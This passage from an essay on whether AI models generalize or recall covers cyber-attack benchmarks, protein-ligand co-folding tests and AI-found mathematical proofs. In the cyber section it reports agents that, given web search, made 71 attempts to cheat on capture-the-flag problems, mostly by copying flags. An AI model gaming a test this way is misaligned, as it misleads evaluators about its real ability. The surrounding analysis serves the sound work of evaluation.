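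The model's best score, 0.870, was on Java, which was absent from the fine-tuning. But all the Java samples came from Juliet, a collection of artificial test programs, and the C and C++ versions of Juliet were in the training data. Recognizing a flaw translated from C into Java may take almost no new reasoning.

The base model had presumably also read about many of the held-out classes before the fine-tuning. Nie and colleagues argue that this knowledge can't explain the result, because the model performed poorly until they trained it. That argument is only partly convincing, since the fine-tuning might have taught the model either a general way to analyze code or how to use facts about flaws that it already had. A stricter test would also keep descriptions and examples of the held-out classes out of the earlier training, which is hardly possible for anyone who starts from an existing model.

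Prior exposure to the surrounding program can also help a model detect a flaw that is new to it. The project test used modified versions of real software, including the web server Nginx. Two commercial models, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, correctly flagged some Nginx functions where the answer depended on how other parts of the program handle requests, even though they weren't shown those parts. The team suspects that the models had already learned Nginx's internals.

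### Live contests and real systems

Another approach uses problems so recent that no solutions exist. In capture-the-flag contests, players break into deliberately flawed programs to recover a hidden string, the flag. In *CTFusion* (2026), Lee, Bae and Yun entered agents in five live contests and compared their results with those on a public set of problems from 2017 to 2023. On average, the agents solved 6.3% of the live problems and 14.4% of the old ones. The gap matters more than the scores, because the agents ran on models that are long out of date (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash).

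Memorized solutions may explain some of the gap. The contests' official weights suggest that the two sets were about equally hard, but weights are a rough guide, and the team says it can't separate difficulty from contamination. When it told agents not to use prior knowledge of the old problems, their success rate fell from 13.6% to 9.7%. This is weak evidence of memorization, because the instruction could also discourage agents from using knowledge they legitimately need.

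When the team gave an agent web search, its success rate on the old, public problems rose from 12.59% to 24.07%, but the logs contained 71 attempts to cheat, 63 of which involved copying a flag directly. A live contest prevents this until someone posts a solution. Its problems may still resemble older ones, which contests don't try to prevent. The team points out that human players normally begin by searching for relevant techniques and related cases. New problems can reuse old techniques, which gives an advantage to players who recognize them.

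Contest problems also contain a flaw that somebody planted. *FrontierCyber*, from the security company Irregular, avoids this by testing models on real phones, databases, routers and software libraries with their normal defenses. Irregular sets the starting position and the goal, such as reading a protected file, but doesn't plant a flaw or suggest a route. The system reveals a hidden value when the model succeeds. Irregular reports that models have found previously unknown flaws, and that one model combined several into a new attack on a mobile device. Its first announcement gives no overall scores.

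A success of this kind is strong evidence that the model didn't simply repeat a published attack. But the systems include FFmpeg, PostgreSQL and Redis, which are among the most widely used programs. When Irregular estimates a challenge's difficulty, it considers how often the software has had flaws before. The suite also contains some older versions with known flaws, which Irregular marks separately because exploiting a known flaw and discovering a new one are different abilities.

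The most recent results come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), whose *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger defenses than the institute's earlier ones and no deliberately planted route. Both models broke through in every completed run, without human help and with their cyber safeguards disabled, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs.

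This is a large gain in ability, and recall of a planted solution can't explain it, because there was none. But the gain may not extend to unfamiliar systems, since the models may have exploited common weaknesses in common software. Before counting a success as evidence about new structures, an evaluator would have to check which steps of the attack had precedents.

### Real systems converge too

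Even if models succeed at these tests largely because new flaws resemble old ones, someone assessing the risk to existing hospitals, banks and factories could reply that this makes no difference. Those organizations also run familiar software, from suppliers that followed the same standards, used the same libraries and made the same mistakes. Whatever helps a model in the test will help it just as much in a real attack, and an attacker doesn't care whether the model reasoned from first principles or recognized a pattern.

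On this view, removing familiar structures from a test would make it worse. Divide all deployed systems into families, let $w_k$ be the share of systems in family $k$, and let $s_k$ be the model's success rate on that family. The chance of success against a randomly chosen system is

$$R = \sum_k w_k s_k.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of systems are familiar, and that the model breaks into 80% of those and 20% of the rest. Its overall break-in rate is then $R = 0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$. An evaluator who tested only unfamiliar systems would report 20% and badly understate the danger.

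*NAME:WRECK* reports that the operating systems behind three of the vulnerable stacks had more than 10 billion deployments. Not every device was vulnerable, but the paper estimates that even if only 1% were, that would be at least 100 million devices. A model that could only recognize this one family of mistakes would still be dangerous, and very useful to the people trying to fix them. Irregular similarly says that a flaw in a common component can affect many systems that use it.

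The reply is right if the question is what a model can do to existing systems. To answer that question, a risk assessor should sample familiar structures in roughly the proportions in which they occur. A high score on such a sample is not inflated, provided that the model couldn't look up the answers.

But the proportions are difficult to get right. The open-source C and C++ programs in CyberGym are convenient to test, but they don't represent web applications, flaws in business logic or the closed software in industrial equipment. Software can also be common in factories but rare in training data. An assessor who cares about harm should weight systems by the damage an attack would do. If the unfamiliar tenth in the example accounted for half of the possible damage, the weighted success rate would fall from 74% to 50%.

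The estimate also goes out of date as developers repair the familiar flaws. Those that remain will tend to be less familiar, so success rates from the old sample will no longer apply. Designers can also remove a whole family of flaws at once by leaving out a feature. The two stacks without message compression, for example, had no compression flaws. Irregular therefore compares models only on the same snapshot of its test and at the same time.

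So a claim such as "this model can find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software" can hold despite the argument from convergent design. The evaluator needs a fair sample of that software and has to rule out recall of particular solutions, but doesn't need structurally new targets. The argument also doesn't rule out an ability to find undisclosed flaws, even if the model depends heavily on knowledge of earlier ones.

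Success on familiar systems doesn't show that the model would do equally well against an unfamiliar architecture. A power company might replace its control network with one in which machines have no fixed addresses, programs can't share memory and every command needs approval from several devices under a newly invented protocol. A model's 80% success rate on ordinary networks would be weak evidence of how well it would do there. The company shouldn't conclude that it is safe, either, because a test on familiar systems can't show that the model would fail on this one.

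## Molecular science: new structures from known families

It is easier to count a protein's relatives in a model's training data than those of a web server or a date parser. Researchers deposit most of the protein structures they determine in one public archive, the Protein Data Bank (PDB), which records release dates, and biologists have spent decades working out which proteins are related. An evaluator can therefore check how closely a protein whose structure was released after a model's training cutoff is related to proteins whose structures were released before it.

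A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Most drugs are small molecules that fit into a pocket in a protein, and chemists call such a molecule a ligand. Drug designers want to know the ligand's pose (its position and shape in the pocket) and its affinity (how strongly it binds). Older docking programs start from a known protein structure and fit the ligand into it. Co-folding models such as AlphaFold 3 start from the protein's amino acid sequence and a description of the ligand's chemistry, and predict the structure of the two together.

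Developers usually test co-folding models on structures released after the training cutoff. But Walters points out in *Three Papers Demonstrating That Cofolding Still Has a Ways to Go* that crystallographers often deposit structures similar or identical to earlier ones. PoseBusters, a widely used test set, contains at least eight structures that are nearly identical to ones from before 2021. Such repeats can result from routine drug development. A company improving a drug may determine the structure of one protein with dozens of slightly different ligands, and each result is a new entry with a new date.

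### Common descent and convergence in proteins

Similar proteins usually descend from a common ancestor. Trypsin and chymotrypsin, for example, are digestive enzymes that cut up other proteins. They have similar sequences and fold the same way because they come from one ancestral gene.

Subtilisin, an enzyme from soil bacteria, cuts up proteins with the same three amino acids as chymotrypsin: a serine, a histidine and an aspartate. The serine attacks the bond, the histidine takes a proton from the serine, and the aspartate keeps the histidine in position. Biochemists call this arrangement a catalytic triad, and its geometry is nearly the same in both enzymes. Almost everything else is different. Chymotrypsin consists mainly of two barrel-shaped domains, while subtilisin has a sheet with helices packed on either side. Along the chain, the three amino acids come in the order histidine, aspartate,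 serine in chymotrypsin, but aspartate, histidine, serine in subtilisin. Biologists therefore regard the triads as a classic case of convergence.

If an evaluator puts chymotrypsin and all its relatives in the training data and subtilisin in the test, subtilisin would count as new under a split by sequence or by fold. Yet its active site has a close counterpart in the training data. Eglin c, a small protein from leeches, blocks both enzymes by inserting the same loop into the active site. A model that had learned how eglin c binds to chymotrypsin might have a good start on predicting how it binds to subtilisin.

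The same training data would help the model much less with subtilisin's overall shape, so subtilisin could be a new target for a test of protein folding but a familiar one for a test of binding.

### Success rates fall with similarity

Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, introduced a test set called Runs N' Poses. It contains 2,600 protein–ligand complexes that the PDB released between 30 September 2021 and January 2025. The first date is the cutoff for the four models they compared: AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1. Each model made 25 predictions per complex, and the main results use the one with the highest confidence score.

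To pass, a prediction had to place the ligand's atoms within 2 ångströms of their true positions (as a root-mean-square distance), which is not much more than the length of a chemical bond. The predicted contacts between ligand and protein also had to score above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

To measure how familiar a complex was, Škrinjar and colleagues compared it with every earlier complex whose protein they could align with its own. They multiplied two quantities:

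$$\text{similarity} = 100 \times \text{pose overlap} \times \text{pocket coverage}.$$

Pose overlap runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the two ligands match in volume and in the placement of their chemical features. Pocket coverage is the share of the pocket's amino acids that line up with the other pocket. A pose overlap of 0.7 and a pocket coverage of 0.9 give a similarity of 63, which drops to 14 if the pocket coverage is only 0.2. Only the highest score against any training complex counts.

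Most of the supposedly new complexes turned out to be familiar. About 75% of the ligands had a similarity above 50. For PoseBusters, the figure was 87%. Polaris' *Runs N' Poses* (2025), a public version of the test set, leaves out ligands with more than 100 close analogs in the training data and sorts the remaining 2,073 complexes into eight groups:

| Similarity to the closest training complex | Complexes |
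| --- | --- |
| 0 to 20 | 76 |
| 20 to 30 | 106 |
| 30 to 40 | 149 |
| 40 to 50 | 272 |
| 50 to 60 | 301 |
| 60 to 70 | 364 |
| 70 to 80 | 328 |
| 80 to 100 | 477 |

Fewer than 4% of these complexes are in the least familiar group, so an average over the whole set says little about them.

All four models did worse as similarity fell. Walters describes the decline as almost linear and notes that, below a similarity of 80, success rates drop noticeably short of the 80% to 90% that most co-folding studies report. Later tests give these success rates for the least familiar group:

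| Model | Success rate (%) | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IsoDDE | 50.0 | Clinical Laboratory International |
| AlphaFold 3 | 23.3 | Clinical Laboratory International |
| AlphaFold 3 | 28.9 | Jang and colleagues |
| ESMFold2 | 27.8 | Jang and colleagues |
| Protenix | 21.1 | Jang and colleagues |
| OpenDDE | 15.6 | Jang and colleagues |

The four lower rows come from *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (Jang, Kim and Ahn, 2026), which used 90 ligands. The two rates for AlphaFold 3 differ by the equivalent of five ligands out of 90, so the smaller differences between models don't mean much.

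Isomorphic Labs (2026) presented IsoDDE as a step beyond AlphaFold 3, and Clinical Laboratory International, a trade magazine, reports that the gain on the least familiar complexes is statistically significant. The earlier models' low success on unfamiliar complexes was evidently not a fixed limit of the approach. IsoDDE may still do better on familiar complexes, since a 50% success rate on the least familiar ones doesn't show how success varies with familiarity.

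### What was unfamiliar about the hard complexes?

The unfamiliar complexes might simply be harder. To check this, Škrinjar and colleagues gave a conventional docking program the correct protein shape and the location of the pocket, and asked it to put the ligand back. It did about equally well at every level of similarity, so the unfamiliar complexes were not unusual in their physics. A very simple method that placed each ligand by copying the closest training ligand also came close to AlphaFold 3 where similarity was high. (It had an unfair advantage, because the team used the correct answer to choose which training ligand to copy.)

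The new complexes often contained familiar proteins. In the group with a similarity of 30 to 40, a test protein shared on average more than 60% of its sequence with the protein in the closest training complex, and more than 80% of the pocket aligned. The models usually found the right pocket, and failed mostly because the ligand sat in it in a way they hadn't seen in training. A rule that calls a protein new if its sequence is less than 40% identical to that of every training protein would miss this difference in binding. It would also count a protein as new if it had the same fold, pocket and binding mode as a training protein but a quite different sequence.

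More training data of the same kind didn't seem to help with novel complexes. Boltz-2 was trained on over 25,000 more PDB entries than Boltz-1, so more of the test complexes had close relatives in its training data. But Škrinjar and colleagues saw no clear improvement on complexes that were equally dissimilar to both models' training data.

Redundancy in the test set doesn't explain the pattern either. The largest cluster of similar complexes contains 171 structures of the SARS-CoV-2 main protease, and the next contains 136 protein kinases. When the team kept only one complex per cluster, success still fell as similarity fell.

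These results are strong evidence for the premise that scores tend to be higher when the training data contain relatives. They are much weaker evidence about convergence, because the similarity measure can hardly detect it. The measure requires aligning two proteins, and alignment programs normally preserve the order of amino acids along the chain. The triads of chymotrypsin and subtilisin come in different orders, so such an alignment can match at most two of the three amino acids. Since the folds also differ, the program may find no useful alignment. A complex whose only relatives are convergent would therefore fall in the least familiar group.

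Some indirect evidence suggests that training data from one protein family can help a model with another. Most of the successes on unfamiliar complexes involved ligands with more than 100 close analogs in the training data, such as cofactors (helper molecules that many enzymes need) and relatives of amino acids and nucleotides. These molecules bind to many different protein families, so a model may have learned how they usually bind and applied that to an unfamiliar pocket. But some of those families could be distantly related, so this doesn't prove that convergence helped.

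Nobody can calculate the similarity score before knowing the true pose. Broster, Popovic and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding*, looked for a substitute using predictions from seven models. They found that the 25 predictions for a complex were either all right or all wrong about three-quarters of the time, and that close agreement among them predicted success better than the model's confidence score or similarity to the training data. Similarity matters, but it leaves much of the variation in success unexplained.

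### When relatives mislead

Familiar families can also lead a model to the wrong answer. Walters describes a study by Nittinger and colleagues of 16 proteins, each with a main binding site and a secondary one. The models placed most main-site ligands correctly but often put secondary-site ligands in the main site too. All the structures dated from before 2021, so the correct answers were probably in the training data. Most published structures of these proteins show a ligand in the main site, and that majority may have outweighed the few exceptions.

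In another study that Walters reviews, Masters and colleagues altered the pocket itself. In one version, they replaced every amino acid near the ligand with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removed nearly all the contacts that should hold the ligand in place. AlphaFold 3 still put the ligand in almost the same position. In the three proteins tested, its distance from the original pose rose from 1.1 to 2.0 ångströms, from 0.4 to 0.7, and from 0.9 to 1.0.

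This suggests that the model recognizes the protein rather than analyzing the forces in the pocket. But a co-folding model has to put the ligand somewhere, even if the ligand wouldn't bind, and the original pocket may be as reasonable a place as any. A wrong answer would be stronger evidence if the model could also have predicted that the ligand doesn't bind.

### Binding strength and the size of the family

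Overlap was a more direct problem in tests of binding affinity. Developers commonly train on PDBbind, a collection of structures with measured binding strengths, and test on CASF-2016, which comes from the same collection. In 2025, Graber and colleagues published PDBbind CleanSplit, a version of the data meant to remove this leakage between training and test sets. Yazdani-Jahromi, Padhi and Garibay (2026) report in *MIRAGE* that such cleaning lowers apparent accuracy. According to the CleanSplit paper's title, resolving the bias improves generalization. Both can be true, because a model that can no longer rely on near-copies may score lower on the old test and still do better on proteins that are really new.

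Cleaning a training set helps only people who can retrain the model. Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues wanted to audit finished models, some with undisclosed training data, so they counted how many structures in PDBbind up to 2019 belong to the same family as the target. A family is a cluster of proteins with at least about 30% sequence identity. The count, called the target's family support, includes the target itself, so a protein with no relatives in the collection has a support of 1.

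They measured accuracy as the correlation between predicted and actual binding strength, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. Correlations tend to be higher when the true values are more spread out, and well-studied families have a wider spread. The team therefore compared only complexes within a fixed range of binding strengths. Two co-folding models, Nesso-1 and Boltz-2, were the main subjects. For comparison, a simple statistical model called a random forest used the ligand's chemical features and the protein's overall amino-acid composition, and made each prediction without having trained on that protein's family. The correlations were:

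| Structures in the family | Nesso-1 | Boltz-2 | Random forest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.105 | −0.030 | 0.259 |
| 2 to 5 | 0.225 | −0.007 | 0.264 |
| 6 to 20 | 0.378 | −0.008 | 0.257 |
| 21 to 80 | 0.421 | 0.420 | 0.254 |
| 81 to 300 | 0.437 | 0.371 | 0.196 |
| 301 or more | 0.551 | 0.585 | 0.177 |

Nesso-1 scores 0.551 on the best-known families and 0.105 on families with a single structure, a gap of +0.446. The random forest's gap is −0.082. If well-known families were simply easier, the random forest should have scored higher on them too.

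The gap doesn't come from the same protein appearing again with another ligand, either. When the team kept only proteins whose exact sequence occurred once in the collection, Nesso-1's gap was +0.49. The gap also barely changed when they gave every family equal weight or left out any one of the seven families in the top group.

On families with no more than five structures, the simple model, a random forest, scored 0.411 and Nesso-1 scored 0.324. (These figures seem to cover the full range of binding strengths, which would explain why they are higher than those in the table.) The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.007 to 0.167, so the forest's lead is real but could be tiny. The forest also had the advantage of training on other complexes from the same collection as the test. Overall, Nesso-1 looked clearly better, at 0.588 against 0.479, so anyone who used the overall scores to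 choose a model for an unfamiliar protein would have picked the weaker one.

### How far does the family average get?

Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues also tried a predictor that uses no information about the ligand. For each target, it predicts the average binding strength of other complexes in the same family. Under a random split of the data, this reached a correlation of 0.564, nearly the same as Nesso-1's overall 0.588.

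For well-known families, Nesso-1 evidently learned more than the family average. That average gives every ligand in a family the same score, so it can't rank two drug candidates for one protein, but Nesso-1 can. Its predictions correlated with the actual differences between complexes at 0.536 within the largest families, compared with −0.046 within families of two to five structures.

A score of 0.588 isn't evidence of general knowledge about binding when a method with no such knowledge can score 0.564, so the near-match reflects the test more than the model. Similarly, a forest given only the protein scored about 0.64 under a random split, but between 0.25 and 0.33 when the team held out whole families.

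### A deficit that was partly missing input

The comparison of large and small families is only observational, because nobody retrained the models with more or fewer relatives. For Boltz-2, the team experimentally varied the input. They had the model predict the pose for 50 targets from families with one structure and 50 from families with at least 301. In one condition, the model received only the protein's own sequence; in the other, it also received an alignment of related sequences from other organisms.

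Related sequences carry information about structure. Two positions in a protein that tend to change together during evolution are often in contact, because a change at one has to fit the other. Sequences are far easier to obtain than structures, so a protein may have thousands of known relatives even if researchers have determined the structure of only one.

Given only the protein's sequence, Boltz-2 placed the ligand correctly for 2% of the targets from single-structure families and 66% of those from large families. When it was also given related sequences, its success rate rose to 46% for single-structure families and stayed at 66% for large ones, which narrowed the gap from 64 percentage points to 20. Of the 50 targets from single-structure families, 22 changed from failure to success and none changed the other way.

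Much of the deficit therefore came from missing input. The model had learned something that worked on unfamiliar families, but it couldn't use it without the related sequences. An evaluator who ran only the version without them would have concluded that Boltz-2 hardly generalizes. The model doesn't seem to need these sequences for familiar families, perhaps because it absorbed equivalent information in training, though the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

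Not every model responds this way. When given related sequences, Chai-1's score rose from 22% to 33% on unfamiliar targets but fell from 58% to 46% on familiar ones, and many of its runs failed to finish. *Assessing the potential of deep learning for protein–ligand docking*, which presents a separate benchmark, reports that AlphaFold 3 depends heavily on related sequences while Chai-1 and Boltz-1 do not.

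The targets in this experiment were also not held out in the usual sense. All the complexes date from 2019 or earlier, and Boltz-2's cutoff for structures is June 2023, so the model had probably trained on many of them. It still placed only one of the 50 ligands from single-structure families correctly when it had no related sequences. Having seen a structure once apparently helped little, whereas some language models recited HumanEval problems word for word. For Boltz-2, whether a target belonged to a large family seems to have mattered much more than whether the target itself was in the training data.

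### How much weight can family support bear?

Family support approximates a model's exposure in training but doesn't count the structures it trained on. PDBbind includes a structure only if someone has measured its binding strength, so a protein with one entry there may have many more in the PDB. Family support also depends on how much interest drug companies have in a protein and how easily it crystallizes. Any of these factors could affect accuracy independently of training.

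Difficulty is the most serious of these alternatives. Given the correct protein structures, the conventional docking program smina placed 86% of ligands correctly for the large families but only 62% for the single-structure ones. Smina learned nothing from either group during the experiment, so the targets from large families must have been easier in some respect. This conflicts somewhat with the Runs N' Poses result, where docking did about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar complexes. The two studies used different programs and definitions of familiarity, and MIRAGE had only 50 targets in each group.

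Smina's gap of about 23 points is close to the 20 points that remained for Boltz-2 after it received related sequences. The two gaps can't be subtracted, because smina started with the correct protein structure and Boltz-2 had to predict it. Still, family exposure may explain little of Boltz-2's remaining gap in this part of the study. The affinity results are stronger evidence for an effect of family exposure, because the random forest used there to check for difficulty showed no gap in favor of large families.

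Boltz-2 made predictions for only 583 of the 3,360 planned complexes, and its affinity gap is no longer statistically clear when every family has equal weight. The evidence for an affinity gap therefore comes mainly from Nesso-1.

Sequence clusters can also miss distant relatives. As an outside check, the team used 643 compounds that researchers had tested against the 2A protease, an enzyme from enterovirus A71. Only two structures from the enzyme's immediate family were public before the cutoffs, so a count based on sequence makes it seem to have almost no relatives. But it has the same general fold as chymotrypsin, which belongs to one of the most thoroughly studied groups of proteins, and a biologist would call it an unusual member of that group.

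The distant relatives don't seem to have helped much with predicting affinity. Ranking the compounds by molecular weight alone gave a correlation of 0.469 with their measured ranking, compared with 0.486 for Nesso-1 and 0.395 for Boltz-2. This is only one protein, but it suggests that a solution sometimes needs a kind of similarity other than a shared fold.

### New molecules for a well-known protein

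The best evidence on the other side concerns Mac1, a part of a SARS-CoV-2 protein that researchers hope to block with drugs. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, published in eLife in 2026, used 551 previously unreleased structures from a drug program. The data were good enough to judge the ligand's pose in 489 of them. AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 placed about 70% of the ligands within 2 ångströms of their observed positions, Boltz-2 placed 53%, and DOCK3.7, a conventional docking program, placed 40%.

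Many of the ligands had little in common with any Mac1 ligand from before the cutoffs, and AlphaFold 3 did about as well on these as on the others. The team found no meaningful relationship between the model's errors and either of two measures of chemical similarity. AlphaFold 3 placed some of the most unusual molecules within 1 ångström of the true pose. These results make it unlikely that the model only copies ligands it has seen.

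The protein, however, was very familiar. As many as 326 of the team's earlier Mac1 ligands were in public databases before the cutoffs. All the new ligands bind in the same active site and tend to make the same contacts, such as stacking against one particular phenylalanine. The two similarity measures compare the ligands' chemical structures, not their positions in the pocket. Škrinjar and colleagues had found that molecules with quite different structures can have nearly the same pose, so many of these ligands could have scored as familiar on that group's measure.

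The Mac1 result also agrees with MIRAGE, where Nesso-1's accuracy rose with family support but not with the ligand's similarity to others in the collection. In both studies, a well-known protein was enough for fairly good predictions about an unfamiliar molecule.

The models did much worse when the protein took an unusual shape. In 19 of the Mac1 structures, part of the protein's backbone twists when the ligand binds, and AlphaFold 3 predicted this in only four. In another 20, a loop swings open by about 8 ångströms, and it predicted none of them. It also predicted the twist in eight cases where the protein kept its normal shape. The packing of molecules in the crystal may have helped hold some of these unusual shapes in place, which a model couldn't have accounted for. But *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (2026) reports a similar weakness in Boltz-2, which predicts individual structures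 accurately but nearly always gets the proportions of a protein's different shapes wrong.

How much this matters to a drug company depends on its target. If the company already has hundreds of structures of the protein, as the Mac1 team did, a test on new ligands for that protein is a good guide to what the model can do for the company. If the target has only one known structure, results from Mac1 or from the well-known families in MIRAGE may be far too optimistic. Walters reports that developers of co-folding methods tend to think most drug discovery involves familiar targets, while many people who work in drug discovery think most effort goes into new ones. Walters suspects the actual balance is somewhere in between.

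## Unpublished results and unsolved problems as test targets

An evaluator who worries about leaked answers can choose a question with no published answer, either because a laboratory hasn't yet released its result or because nobody has solved the problem. A model can't recite an unpublished answer, but it may have read nearly all the work leading up to it.

Human researchers are often in the same position. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that such multiple discoveries are the normal case in science, because everyone who knows the same prior work can reach the same result. He thought many discoveries look unique only because other groups gave up when the first one published. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton later objected that chance alone would produce many of these coincidences.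 Whoever is right, an unpublished result is still close to the existing literature if other people could have reached it from there.

### A finding about phage tails

In 2025, José Penadés of Imperial College London gave Google's AI co-scientist a question that his team had already answered but not published. The co-scientist is a set of agents, built on the Gemini model, that propose, criticize and rank hypotheses. The question was about cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA that sit in bacterial chromosomes and travel between cells in virus-like particles. A phage (a virus that infects bacteria) typically has a head that holds its DNA and a tail that attaches to the bacterium, and a given tail usually fits only certain species. Cf-PICIs make their own heads but no tails, yet very similar cf-PICIs turn up in quite different species.

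The team's experiments had shown that the heads can pick up tails from various phages, including those that infect other species. After two days, the co-scientist's top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs widen their host range by interacting with different phage tails, which matched the finding.

New Scientist then reported that the co-scientist had received a 2023 paper by Penadés's team on how these elements spread by taking tails from phages. Biologists also knew that tails help determine which bacteria a phage can enter. The missing step was to recognize that the tails needn't come from a phage in the same cell. The team's assumption that they did had held it back. Penadés agreed that all the pieces had already been published, but replied that the system had put them together.

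That is a fair reply, since the researchers had not put them together themselves in the 2023 paper. But the step may have been easier for a system that didn't share their assumption. The question also helped, because asking how cf-PICIs reach new species draws attention to whatever determines which species they can enter. The published work left little of the hypothesis unexplained, so its generalization difficulty was low. The test also covered only one question, and the evidence that the hypothesis was correct came from the team's experiments.

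### Open problems with published answers

The mathematician Paul Erdős left many unsolved problems, and Thomas Bloom maintains a website that lists about 1,000 of them. According to The Decoder, about 380 had solutions by September 2025, and people and AI systems solved roughly 50 more in early 2026.

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Live in the Future (2026) recounts that the model had found existing solutions in the literature, and that Bloom, whose site lists the problems, called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation". On the site, "open" means only that Bloom doesn't know of a solution.

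This turned out to be a common problem. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026), by a team that included Google DeepMind researchers, describes a search through 700 problems that the site listed as open. The team settled 13 of them, eight by finding an existing solution and five with solutions that seemed to be new. It concluded that the problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than hard. It also warned that a model may reproduce an argument from its training data without anyone noticing.

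Mathematicians now check correctness and novelty separately. A person or a proof checker such as Lean verifies the proof, and someone else searches for earlier solutions, often with the help of another model. Terence Tao's public list of AI contributions to Erdős problems records whether such a search found anything. Lean can't check novelty, since a proof published in 1965 is just as valid as a new one. The search can also miss earlier solutions, because an old paper may use different terms or prove the result in passing.

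The First Proof test avoids much of this uncertainty because its questions come directly from researchers. According to Nature, ten researchers each contributed a question that they had solved in their own work but had not published, and that had not appeared online. This protects well against recitation, but each question, like Penadés's, comes from a line of research whose earlier papers may be public.

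### Two refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In autumn 2026, AI models solved problems so central to mathematics and computer science that a forgotten solution was very unlikely to exist already. Two companies solved one of these problems at nearly the same time.

The 3-SAT problem asks whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three of them. Trying every assignment takes about $2^n$ steps. In 1999, Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that every method needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some fixed c greater than zero. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports, OpenAI announced a refutation in the last week of October, and Anthropic released its own soon afterwards. According to Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead,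 Long Live SH*, both algorithms count all the satisfying assignments in

$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

steps. For large enough n, that is fewer than $2^{cn}$, however small c is.

Both algorithms can start from the same formula, which expresses the number of satisfying assignments as a sum, over all assignments, of a product of small factors, one for each condition. Computer scientists have used such sums since the early 1990s. The two algorithms compute the sum in quite different ways.

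Goenka and Jhanwar (2026), in *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #3SAT*, adapted both methods to a related problem. They describe OpenAI's method as rational interpolation. It substitutes fractions for the zeros and ones in the factors, then recovers the true count from many such evaluations, much as one recovers a polynomial from enough of its values. In their adaptation, OpenAI's method needs only modest memory, while Anthropic's runs slightly faster when there are few conditions per variable.

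*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) explains Anthropic's method. The method sorts the conditions into groups and treats each group as a node in a fully connected network. Equality tests on the connections ensure that anything two groups share has the same value in both. The algorithm rewrites products of these tests as sums of positive and negative terms, each of which takes little computation in its own order. It then merges nodes and repeats the process on the smaller network. Majdoddin also proved a limit on how well a broad family of such algorithms can perform. OpenAI's algorithm falls outside that family, which is good evidence that the two methods differ in more than notation.

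A program described in *ProofDiff* (2026) makes this kind of comparison step by step. In one example, Claude Opus 5 wrote two proofs that the real numbers can't be put in a numbered list, one using the diagonal argument and one using measure theory. At a confidence threshold of 0.75, the program kept only two of six candidate matches: the definitions and the conclusion. The two refutations seem to be related in much the same way.

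The two results also appear to be independent of each other. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input on 16 October, ten days before OpenAI's announcement, when there was no public refutation to copy. The date comes from Anthropic itself, but copying would be unlikely to produce such a different method. But the two models presumably learned from much of the same public literature, so their successes are not independent evidence of how far a model can go beyond it.

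### What near-simultaneous proofs suggest

The coincidence in time is weaker evidence that the refutation was close to existing work than it would be for two human teams. Merton's argument suggests that a result found twice had come within reach, usually because capable people were waiting for an ingredient that then arrived. But this hypothesis was 27 years old, and some of the ingredients were much older. One version of Anthropic's basic step uses the eight-square identity, a piece of algebra from the early nineteenth century. The main thing to arrive in 2026 was more likely models able to find the right combination.

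Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted shorter, simpler proofs within days, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported another simplification a month later. A target is only as new as its most familiar solution, so a short proof from well-known parts would lower the estimate of how new this target was. However, people who simplify a proof already know that the result is true and which idea made it work, so a short proof in November doesn't show that anyone was close to finding it in September.

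Another pair of proofs appeared on 23 November, first from Anthropic and then from OpenAI. Both were of a conjecture known as VP ≠ VNP, which says that the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers, can't be computed with a polynomial number of additions and multiplications. A closely related quantity, the determinant, can. According to Aaronson (2026) in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic proved that the permanent of a table with n rows takes at least $\exp(\Omega(\log^{4/3} n))$ operations to compute, and OpenAI proved the same with 5/4 in place of 4/3. The different exponents suggest that the arguments differ somewhere, but don't show how much they share.

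Release dates are a poor guide to when people or models found something. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes how rumors of an OpenAI proof led three computer scientists to rush out a result of their own. A company has the same incentive when it hears that a rival has a proof. A rumor can also help people solve a problem, since they learn that it has a solution and is worth more effort.

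OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, is a clearer case of common descent. Scientific American reports that the AI used forcing, an approach that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. Meanwhile, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, working with several AI models, had built on the same work to obtain a result on the related Euler equations. Willison describes how rumors passed between the two groups before either had published, and how Buckmaster and Alpöge learned that OpenAI's team was using a similar approach.

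### How new were the ideas?

These proofs show that models can succeed where there was no solution to copy. It is far harder to tell how much the proofs differ from earlier work, and the best evidence so far is the judgment of specialists.

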